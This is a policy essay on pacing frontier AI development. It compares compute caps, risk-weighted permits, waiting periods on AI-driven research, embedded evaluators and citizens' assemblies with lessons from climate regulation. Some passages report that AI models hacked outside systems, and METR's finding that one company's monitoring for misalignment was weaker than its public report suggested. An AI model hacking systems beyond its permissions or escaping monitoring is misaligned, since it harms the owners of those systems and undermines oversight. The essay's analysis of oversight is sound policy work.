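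Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, making training nearly three times as efficient each year. If efficiency triples each year, a company under a fixed compute cap will have nine times as much effective compute after two years. Effective compute is the amount the company would have needed to train the same model with the old methods. To hold it steady, a regulator would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year.

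Ho and colleagues thought the halving time could be from 5 to 14 months, so the gain after two years could be between 3 and 28 times. Their estimate also predates the period when AI began to do much of the research. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If training methods are now improving at twice the old rate too, the gain would be 9 times in one year and 81 times in two. An AI regulator would need a formula, similar to Europe's reserve, that lowers the cap as measured efficiency rises.

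The calculation applies best to a cap on single training runs. A cap on all research compute also slows the improvement in methods, because researchers discover better methods by running experiments, which need compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this using the time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI system can complete. In its model, if compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. The model assumes that better methods come from experiments, and it excludes the future many advocates of pacing fear most, in which AI rapidly improves its own software without more compute. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a LessWrong post, estimates that a tenth of the research compute would make AI's final rapid advance about six times slower, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure is between 3.5 and 8.

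The most detailed proposal of this kind comes from the AI Futures Project. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable and shifting the rest to serving customers and safety research. In its illustration, a company starts with 64 per cent in capability research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a limit of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by about a year. Because the limit applies to a share, it permits more capability research as companies buy more chips. If a company's compute doubles every six months, as Gan's model assumes, then after about 13 months 15 per cent of its compute will be as much as the 64 per cent it started with. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably not enough and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

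A limit can also cause problems when it ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that restricting training compute leads to rapid progress later if the restriction ends suddenly and companies can then largely catch up to where they would have been without it. Relaxing the limit in small steps avoids most of this problem.

### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph proposes a permit market for compute. A regulator would define which training runs are high-stakes and cap their total compute, and companies would buy and trade permits to use it. Independent evaluators would assign each company a multiplier, based on its safeguards, that sets how many permits it needs per unit of compute. To use 100 units, a company with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8 would need 80 permits, while a careless one with a multiplier of 1.5 would need 150. Safety work would therefore save a company money.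 Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the rules, and money from permit auctions could pay for auditors in countries that have none.

The multiplier is the proposal's best idea but also its weak point, because evaluators would have to judge a model's capabilities to set it. Christoph favours compute because such judgements are subjective. His precedent is banking, where regulators require banks to hold more capital against riskier loans. Many large banks calculated those risks with their own models, and in 2017 regulators agreed to limit how far the models could lower the requirement. An AI regulator would probably need to set a similar minimum for the multiplier.

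Trading is harder to defend. Trading carbon permits doesn't harm the climate, because a tonne has the same effect wherever a company emits it. With AI, the danger may depend on how much compute one company concentrates in one model. If the richest company bought everyone else's permits, total compute would stay under the cap while the strongest model became much stronger. With so few buyers, a company could also buy permits just to keep them from a rival. Christoph acknowledges that compute is not the same as harm and that permits would be one layer among several. Non-tradable permits would keep the multiplier and lose little, since a market with so few traders would price permits poorly anyway.

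### A waiting period for self-improvement

Amodei's November outline for a federal law proposes a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Once a company has finished a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, it could not use the model to improve later frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The outline has four other parts:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or to use one internally.
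- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block both training and release through a defined procedure.
- Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.
- Models that reach certain capability thresholds could not go further without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period has the most effect when AI is speeding up research, which is when it is needed. If new models arrive once a year, a 75-day wait keeps each one out of research for about a fifth of that year. If AI speeds up research so much that a new model arrives every month, researchers are always working with a model two or three generations old, which weakens the feedback that produced the acceleration.

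Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. The Straits Times attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to balance safety against investors' demands. Amodei says the wait may get longer. Critics at the AI Futures Project have estimated how much time each measure would gain (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

| Measure | Estimated delay |
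|---|---|
| Limit of 15% on compute for capability research | About a year |
| Wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months to fully automated AI research, 3.5–5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two points |
| Six-week postponement of pretraining | 2–3 days |

The last row is small because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks the figure is slightly too low. All the estimates come from one group, which wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. Lifland calls the uncertainty high. The estimate for the 60-to-90-day wait is generous because it assumes the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei would apply it only to "significantly greater capabilities", so someone would still have to measure capability.

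Lifland nevertheless likes the idea and would lengthen the wait. The earlier *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates compute caps as similar to a wait or slightly better than one, and a combination as best, because a cap slows research immediately while a wait has more lasting benefits. Lifland disagrees more sharply with the capability thresholds, which would make the pace depend on judgements of safety, and prefers compute caps to them. He thinks contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but would still rather have a government make them than the companies.

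A national speed limit would partly slow foreign developers too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal American methods, so they would gain less from either if American companies slowed down. States may act before Congress does. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state senator have introduced a bill with its own speed limits, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

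### What national emissions reports miss

Most climate verification starts with governments reporting their own emissions. They compile national inventories by multiplying the amount of each activity by a standard factor, such as tonnes of coal burned by the carbon dioxide released per tonne. Richer countries have submitted inventories every year since the 1990s, and experts from other countries review them. Developing countries reported only occasionally until the Paris Agreement called for a report every two years from nearly every country.

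This works well for power stations, because their operators keep careful records of the fuel they buy, but badly for leaks and forests. In 2018 Ramón Alvarez and colleagues measured methane around American oil and gas facilities and put the industry's emissions about 60 per cent above the government's estimate. They suspected that the official method missed releases during abnormal conditions, when equipment fails. In 2021 *The Washington Post* compared the reports of 196 countries with independent estimates of global emissions and found a gap of at least 8.5 billion tonnes a year. Much of it came from the rules for counting carbon that land and forests absorb.

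AI companies' reports could miss rare events, as the methane inventories did. A company can report its usual test results accurately and still miss a day when hundreds of agents do something nobody expected.

### How air samples exposed illegal CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol required all production of the chemical CFC-11 to end by 2010, and countries had reported almost none since 2006. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the amount in the air was falling more slowly than it should. The best explanation was that emissions had risen by about 25 per cent since 2012, so somebody was probably making it again.

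The first measurements narrowed the source only to eastern Asia. That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They could not locate the rest because few stations elsewhere were close enough to the possible sources. China inspected factories and tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their earlier level.

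Scientists could sample air in South Korea without China's permission, and they measured the gas itself, so no factory accounts could have hidden it. Even so, they discovered the increase about six years after it began. That delay was tolerable for a gas that damages the ozone layer over decades, but it would make such monitoring useless for AI, where Amodei's waiting period lasts less than three months.

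### Who could check on AI companies

Outsiders cannot detect a training run by sampling the air. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* says, "You cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor." But a bank's risks are not visible from outside either, so regulators read its records and work in its offices. Regulators could use versions of both methods at AI companies.

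Checking compliance starts with records. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between capability research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. These reports would serve the same purpose for AI as emissions inventories do for climate governance. Lifland argues that nearly every limit on research, including a waiting period, depends on them, because an auditor can't confirm that a model sat idle without knowing what the company's computers were doing.

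For AI, the closest equivalent to air samples would be records kept by third parties. Chipmakers know how many chips they sold, cloud providers know how many hours of computing they billed, and power companies know how much electricity a data centre used. A regulator could compare these records with a company's own report, much as tax authorities compare an employee's return with the employer's. The comparison would show how much computing took place but not its purpose. These third parties are also less independent than an air-monitoring station, since Google and Amazon, for example, supply computing to Anthropic and have invested in it.

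Only people inside a company can see what its computing is used for. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace and cites the supervisors who work inside large banks. But evaluators with employee-like access also need a regulator that will act on what they report. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was and had not acted forcefully enough on the problems they did find.

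Who pays the auditors also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors reported a suspicious number of results just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues changed this for a random group of factories in an experiment published in 2013. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a violation as compliance, and the factories began to pollute less. Legislators could copy this arrangement cheaply for AI by charging frontier companies a fee and having an agency assign the evaluators. But few organisations have the skill to evaluate a frontier model, so the agency may have hardly any to choose from.

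### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

On 20 October 2026, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, an early test of outside scrutiny. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

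The review partly answers the worry that METR is too close to Anthropic, since an evaluator that wanted to please the company would hardly have published that sentence. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and they led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public report alone was therefore too reassuring. The gap resembles the one between reported and measured methane emissions, except that outsiders can't repeat METR's check because the examples remain secret.

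If the risk is low mainly because the models are weak, a finding of low risk stops being reassuring as they improve, and METR found in November that they were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A regulator with such a finding would struggle to justify blocking the current model, because the evidence does not show that it is dangerous, but would also have no evidence that the next one will be safe. Under Amodei's outline, the agency could instead lengthen the waiting period. If it did so whenever an independent reviewer found a company's evidence inadequate, it would not need to prove danger, and the company would have a reason to produce better evidence.

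## Keeping a policy in force when powerful groups oppose it

An agency with the power to adjust a waiting period could shorten it, and a new legislature could abolish the agency. Many climate policies have been reversed in similar ways, mostly by elected governments acting within the law. The climate policies that survived a hostile government offer lessons for making a pacing rule last beyond one presidential term.

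### Why opponents organise better than supporters

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why a small group whose members each have a lot at stake often defeats a large group whose members each have little. Suppose a climate law costs 100 companies $50 million each and gives 300 million people a benefit worth $30 each. Society gains $9 billion and loses $5 billion, so the law is worth having. But each company has reason to spend millions fighting it, while hardly anyone would give up an evening to protect $30. The companies also start paying immediately, whereas many who would benefit are children or not yet born.

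Aklin and Mildenberger blame weak climate policy on this kind of domestic conflict. The Waxman–Markey bill shows how much difference lobbying can make. It would have created a national market in emission permits in the United States. It passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but never reached a vote in the Senate. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*.

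The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode identified the companies expected to lose from the bill by comparing share prices with a prediction market, where people bet on whether it would pass. If a company's shares fell when the bill's chances rose, investors expected the company to lose, as emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* explains. Meng and Rode found that the losers lobbied more effectively than the winners. They calculated that lobbying on both sides together cut the bill's chances from 55 to 42 per cent, at an expected cost to society of $60 billion in climate damage, or about $86 for each dollar spent on lobbying.

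The estimate of a 13-point drop depends on a theoretical model of how lobbyists compete, so it is less certain than the spending figures. It also concerns a bill that never became law, but companies that dislike an existing law have the same reasons to fight it. emLab suggests that legislators could improve a bill's chances by choosing carefully which companies receive free permits.

### Carbon prices in Australia and Canada

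Before Australia's 2010 election, Labor prime minister Julia Gillard promised not to introduce a carbon tax. She then needed the Greens' support to govern, and from July 2012 her government charged the largest emitters A$23 a tonne. Tony Abbott campaigned to "axe the tax", won the September 2013 election and repealed the charge in July 2014. Marianna O'Gorman and Frank Jotzo estimated that it had cut the power sector's emissions by 11–17 million tonnes in two years, so the policy was working when Parliament ended it.

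Gillard had used some of the revenue for tax cuts and higher pensions to offset higher electricity prices. Abbott kept both when he repealed the carbon price, so households lost nothing. He also tried to abolish the Clean Energy Finance Corporation, a state-owned bank that Labor had set up in the same package, but the Senate refused. The bank had defenders that the carbon price had lacked, because it was earning a return and lending to projects around the country.

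Canada tried to win public support for carbon pricing by giving people cash. From 2019 the federal government charged for the carbon in fuel in provinces without their own adequate scheme, and returned most of the money to households. In 2022 Mildenberger and other colleagues found that many Canadians did not know how much they received, and that the rebates had done little for public support. Prime Minister Mark Carney ended the consumer charge on 1 April 2025, weeks before an election, but kept the charge on heavy industry.

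A limit on AI development would be less likely than these taxes to anger voters, because it would add nothing to their fuel bills and most people would hardly notice a model arriving three months late. AI companies would notice the delay, though, and could still oppose the limit.

### The American reversals of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 Congress cut short the 2022 climate law's tax credits for wind, solar and electric cars. On 12 February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 endangerment finding, a formal conclusion that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which had obliged it to regulate them under the Clean Air Act. The same action repealed every federal greenhouse gas standard for vehicles (Jones Day, *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*, 2026). The repeal took effect on 20 April (Chemnick, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*,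 2026).

The EPA argued that the Clean Air Act does not cover pollutants without direct local or regional effects, that new American vehicles emit too little to endanger anyone, and that regulating them is costly and futile. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program warns that if the courts accept the first argument, future administrations could not regulate greenhouse gases under the act either. The futility argument is the one free riders make, and officials could use it against a national limit on AI.

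Opponents have challenged most of these changes in court. *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026) describes where the vehicle and power plant cases stood on 19 November. Law360's *DC Circ. Leaves EPA Grant Injunction Intact* and *DC Circ. Not Fan Of EPA's Citation Habits In Methane Appeal* cover related disputes.

| Federal policy | What the administration did | Legal position in late 2026 |
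|---|---|---|
| Endangerment finding and vehicle standards | Repealed them | Repeal in force, challenge pending |
| 2024 carbon limits for power plants | Repealed part of them | Health groups sued in September, states and cities in October |
| $20 billion in clean-energy grants | Tried to freeze the money | Appeals court upheld an order blocking the freeze in August |
| Methane rules for oil and gas | Extended the deadlines | Appeals judges sounded doubtful at an October hearing |

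The Environmental Defense Fund, which opposes the power plant repeal, projects that the repeal could add 7.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2047 and cause up to 84,000 early deaths.

The courts may not save the finding this time. A federal appeals court rejected challenges to it in 2012 and 2023, according to Mondaq's *The Future of Climate Change Regulation and Litigation*. But the law firm Davis Polk notes that the 2012 ruling relied on a doctrine that required judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024. Congress could have prevented the dispute by clearly naming greenhouse gases in the Clean Air Act, but it never did, so the policy came to depend on a finding that the agency could withdraw.

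### Legal budgets and independent advisers

Britain put its climate policy into law with the Climate Change Act 2008, which only a handful of MPs voted against. The act requires the government to set a legal limit on total emissions for each five-year period, about 12 years in advance. An independent body, the Climate Change Committee, recommends each limit and reports to Parliament every year. Ministers who reject its advice on a limit must explain why.

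Britain's Climate Change Act has so far lasted through two changes of governing party and many changes of prime minister. Britain stayed within its first three carbon budgets, which covered 2008 to 2022, and by 2024 it had closed its last coal power station and halved its emissions from their 1990 level. The act also gives judges something definite to enforce. In 2022 and 2024 the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting the budgets were unlawful.

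The early budgets were fairly easy to meet, however, because the financial crisis reduced emissions soon after the act passed. A legal target also doesn't guarantee the policies needed to meet it. In 2024 the committee found credible plans for only about a third of the cuts needed by 2030. In 2023 Rishi Sunak postponed the ban on new petrol cars by five years, even though the budgets it was meant to help meet remained in force.

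The main threat to the UK's Climate Change Act is now repeal, which needs only a simple majority in Parliament. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it if her party won the next election. Reform UK, then leading the polls, also opposed the net-zero target. While the main parties agreed on the goal, the act made retreat visible and awkward, but it had no means of preserving that agreement.

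A statute still protects an oversight body better than an executive order does. In 2022 the US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate serious hacking incidents, and in January 2025 a departmental memo dissolved it in the middle of an investigation. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes under a law passed by Congress, has lasted since 1967. An AI oversight body that exists only by presidential order will probably last only about as long as the administration that created it.

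### What judges can enforce

In 2015 the Urgenda Foundation, a campaign group, and about 900 citizens won a case in which a Dutch court ordered the government to cut the country's emissions to at least 25 per cent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019. The government closed a coal plant in Amsterdam about five years early, and emissions in 2020 were just over 25 per cent below the 1990 level. The pandemic and a mild winter helped lower emissions that year, and they rose again in 2021.

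Courts have been less willing to set limits for companies. In 2021 another Dutch court ordered Shell to cut the emissions from its business and products by 45 per cent by 2030, but an appeals court overturned the order in 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to reduce emissions but found no scientific basis for applying a particular percentage to a single company.

Climate campaigners won their broadest victory in July 2025, when the International Court of Justice held in a unanimous advisory opinion that governments have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. The court also held that a government that fails to control emissions, including by subsidising fossil fuels, may have to compensate others. The opinion isn't binding, but national judges can rely on it.

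The duty to prevent serious harm across borders is older than climate treaties, so a country hurt by another's AI could invoke it too. Its case would be harder to win than the climate cases were. Urgenda's lawyers could cite a range of emissions cuts that the IPCC had published and governments had repeatedly acknowledged, and the international court could rely on IPCC findings that governments had approved. AI has no agreed safe limit for a judge to enforce, so judges could more easily rule against a company for skipping a step the law required, such as a test or a waiting period.

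### How solar subsidies created their own supporters

In 2000, Germany guaranteed anyone who generated solar power a fixed price for 20 years. Electricity customers paid for it through a surcharge. Households and farmers put panels on their roofs, manufacturers expanded to supply them, and factories in China later expanded much further. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the world's total capacity has doubled, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90 per cent.

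The policy therefore gained supporters as it became less necessary. When Angela Merkel's government proposed steep cuts to the payments in 2012, state governments, including some led by her own party in regions with solar factories, forced a compromise. Jonas Meckling and colleagues argued in 2015 that governments should generally support clean industries before putting a price on carbon, because those industries will then lobby for the price.

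Having beneficiaries does not always protect a policy. After the financial crisis, Spain cut the payments it had promised to existing solar plants, and investors spent years suing it. In the United States, most of the factory investment that followed the 2022 climate law went to Republican districts, and 18 House Republicans asked their leaders in 2024 to keep its tax credits. The next year, nearly all of those still in Congress voted for the bill that ended the wind and solar credits early. Credits for batteries, nuclear power and factories fared better. The law was less than three years old, while the German scheme had been creating owners and installers for twelve years, but party loyalty also outweighed local jobs.

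### Auditing, security and insurance as substitutes for solar

AI safety has no equivalent of the solar panel, because developers don't gain capability by going slowly. But some businesses could profit from rules on AI and might defend them.

Auditors are the most obvious group to defend a law that requires audits, since it creates their market. But they would have no similar interest in keeping the audits strict. Bullock (2026) warns of this problem in *Congress Should Do Something*, citing an Illinois law under which AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories once did. Karpf makes a similar point about embedded evaluators, comparing them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He notes that entry-level jobs at Anthropic can pay around $400,000, so an evaluator earning a fraction of that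 will be tempted to apply for one.

Security firms have customers whatever the law requires, because no company wants thieves to take its models or agents to break into its systems. Better security also helps pacing directly, by making it harder for rivals to steal models from a developer that has agreed to slow down. But these firms sell more when AI becomes more dangerous, so they have little reason to want its development slowed.

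Insurers come closest, because they lose money when something goes wrong. In the nineteenth century, American boiler insurers inspected their customers' boilers and refused to cover unsafe ones. Insurers could likewise charge AI companies less if they tested their agents more carefully. But insurers need to estimate the chance of a loss, and in 2025 some large American ones asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. No insurer could pay for a global catastrophe. Insurance also matters only if victims can sue AI companies, which courts or legislators could prevent.

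These three industries could help keep testing and reporting rules in force.

### What the AI industry stands to lose

AI companies have told investors to expect rapid growth. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a value above $2 trillion, while also warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If a slowdown delayed all the future profits of a $2 trillion company by a year, and investors discounted them at 10 per cent a year, the company would lose about $180 billion of its value. This is an upper estimate, because existing products would keep earning money and rivals would slow down too. Even a tenth of that loss would be about 25 times what companies spent lobbying on Waxman–Markey.

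The evidence that safety can outweigh money is mixed. OpenAI's chief executive said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". On the same day, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

The industry has also begun to spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025 to oppose what it sees as excessive regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports safeguards. Nobody has measured what this money achieved. If Meng and Rode's result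 applies to AI, a company that supports a rule would get less influence per dollar than the companies that expect to lose from it.

A company's self-interest can help a good policy, as it did with the Kigali Amendment, so self-interest alone doesn't settle Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. The test is whether a rule keeps out competitors for no safety benefit. A speed limit on every frontier company would preserve the existing leader's position, which supports Sacks. But the main bill before Congress weakens his case, because it puts its heaviest duties on roughly five very large companies and much lighter ones on smaller companies. Sacks himself praised the White House Accord, under which companies police themselves, as proof that they were "accepting responsibility".

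### Data centres and local opposition

Opponents of AI have won most often in local fights over data centres. In November 2026 American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 ballot measures CNBC counted, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Olson's reasoning explains why, since a data centre's noise, water use and effect on electricity bills fall on a particular town and give the neighbours enough at stake to organise.

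Local votes against data centres could slow AI by making computing scarcer, but they are a poor substitute for a policy on pace. A town can't tell whether a building will be used to train a frontier model or to answer customers' questions, and the developer can build elsewhere. The neighbours are also mostly concerned about bills and pollution, so a company might win many of them over with money, as some wind farm developers have, without slowing its research.

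### State laws and federal pre-emption

California, New York and Illinois have each passed laws that make frontier companies publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but none of these laws limits the pace of development. On 3 September, the laws' sponsors asked the companies to negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The sponsors thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. Their approach would expose the companies to the antitrust claims that followed two weeks later.

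The industry would prefer a single federal law that overrides state laws, an approach called pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to ban enforcement of state AI laws for ten years and put almost nothing in their place. A draft bill of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would give more in return. States could not regulate the development of AI models specifically for three years, but a federal agency would license auditors and set minimum standards for safety plans. Bullock considers it the best federal framework proposed so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as drafted, because courts would probably read the ban on state laws broadly.

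In July Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act. It would override state laws only on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. But the official in charge would have no fixed term and no guaranteed budget. The bill also doesn't tie the ban on state laws to the federal duties, so the ban would remain even if a court struck down the duties.

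Cities and counties have sued oil companies under state law for the costs of warming, and in October 2026 the Supreme Court heard one such case, from Boulder, Colorado. The companies argue that federal law, including the Clean Air Act, bars these claims. The EPA argues that the same act gives it no authority to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles. If both arguments succeed, federal law will stop the states from acting on a problem that it does not address.

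States can also keep a policy in force when the federal government drops it. California's carbon market continued after both of President Trump's election victories, and in 2025 the state extended it to 2045. But in June 2025 Congress revoked the state's permission to set its own vehicle standards. A federal AI law that set a minimum and let states add to it would be harder to undo than one that replaced state laws, because opponents would have to win in several places.

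### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

Most of these devices leave the decision with politicians, who need campaign money, or companies, which need growth. A citizens' assembly gives it to ordinary people, chosen at random to match the population, who hear from experts and then make recommendations. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes one for the pace of AI. Hélène Landemore, a Yale political theorist who studies such assemblies, wrote the essay with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister.

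Landemore and Tang describe a race between companies in the United States inside a race between the United States and China. The race with China gives the companies their best excuse not to slow down. Landemore and Tang see both races as problems of trust, and compare the racers to hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. The hunters need to see that the others are staying, but they don't need a ruler to force them to stay.

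For AI, that assurance requires verification and a witness that every side believes. Landemore and Tang think embedded evaluators could provide some of the verification. But evaluators brought in by a company to apply its own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang want an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both frontier companies and national governments.

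Landemore had explained how a worldwide process could work a month earlier, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. It has three stages:

1. AI chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from the technology, and produce a draft statement within months.
2. People from many countries would debate the draft online, with AI systems moderating.
3. National assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would feed into a global one that could approve, change or replace the result.

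The outcome would not bind anyone legally, but governments that ignored it could lose access to joint research or chips. The second stage has some precedent, since in 2022 Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss harassment in virtual reality. The first stage is in tension with the September essay because it would run on the platforms of the companies whose pace is in question. Another problem, which Landemore acknowledges, is *The Economist*'s finding that AI models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in the countries it compared.

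Climate assemblies have a mixed record. In 2019, after protests had forced him to suspend a fuel tax, President Emmanuel Macron convened 150 French citizens to find fair ways of cutting emissions. They made 149 proposals, and he promised to pass them on "without filter" but rejected three almost immediately. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which advocates assemblies, puts the share implemented at more than 60 per cent. The French news site Reporterre found that the government had adopted only about 10 per cent unchanged by early 2021. The gap depends largely on how one counts weakened proposals, but the citizens gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

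Ireland's assembly did better. It considered climate change in 2017, a parliamentary committee took up its recommendations, and in 2021 Ireland passed a law with binding carbon budgets. The country is still far from meeting them. In both countries the assembly proposed measures that elected politicians had avoided, but depended on those politicians to carry them out.

*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests a sensible limit on the role of assemblies. They are good at deciding how much risk a society should accept and for what purpose, and they can do this without diagnosing a technical emergency. An American assembly could therefore say how much delay people would accept for a given reduction in risk, and leave evaluators to judge whether a model meets the standard. The claim that a global assembly could reassure rival governments is much weaker. Washington would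 doubt that Chinese members could speak freely, and Beijing might well doubt an assembly convened by Western academics.

### Whether pacing has become a partisan issue

Climate change has become a partisan issue in the United States. Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright analysed Gallup polls and found that in 1997 about half of each party's supporters thought the effects of warming had begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. Once the parties had divided, each change of government put climate policy at risk.

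*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls on AI, four of which published results by party.

| Poll (2026) | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | AI use is moving too quickly | 64% | 54% | 10 points |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | Companies should slow down or stop | 68% | 41% | 27 points |
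| AP-NORC, September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| Economist/YouGov, October | AI is advancing too quickly | 82% | 59% | 23 points |

AI is already a somewhat partisan issue, but less so than climate change was in 2008. In three of the four polls, most Republicans also thought AI was moving too fast. The exception is the CBS poll, the only one that asked what companies should do. Republicans evidently find it easier to worry about AI's speed than to endorse a slowdown that their president has rejected.

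Support also depends heavily on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac University asked in September whether companies should stop or slow down the development of powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", and 77 per cent said yes. A CBS poll a week earlier left out that condition and found 55 per cent support. Advocates of pacing would probably keep more Republican support by tying a delay to a specific test than by asking for a general slowdown.

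The gap was wider in the autumn than in January, as one would expect if voters were following their leaders. In September, Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, and Democrats used his resistance to regulation against Republicans in the midterm campaign. But the January poll used a different question from the later ones, so the comparison can't establish a trend. Fox could remove much of the doubt by asking its January question again.
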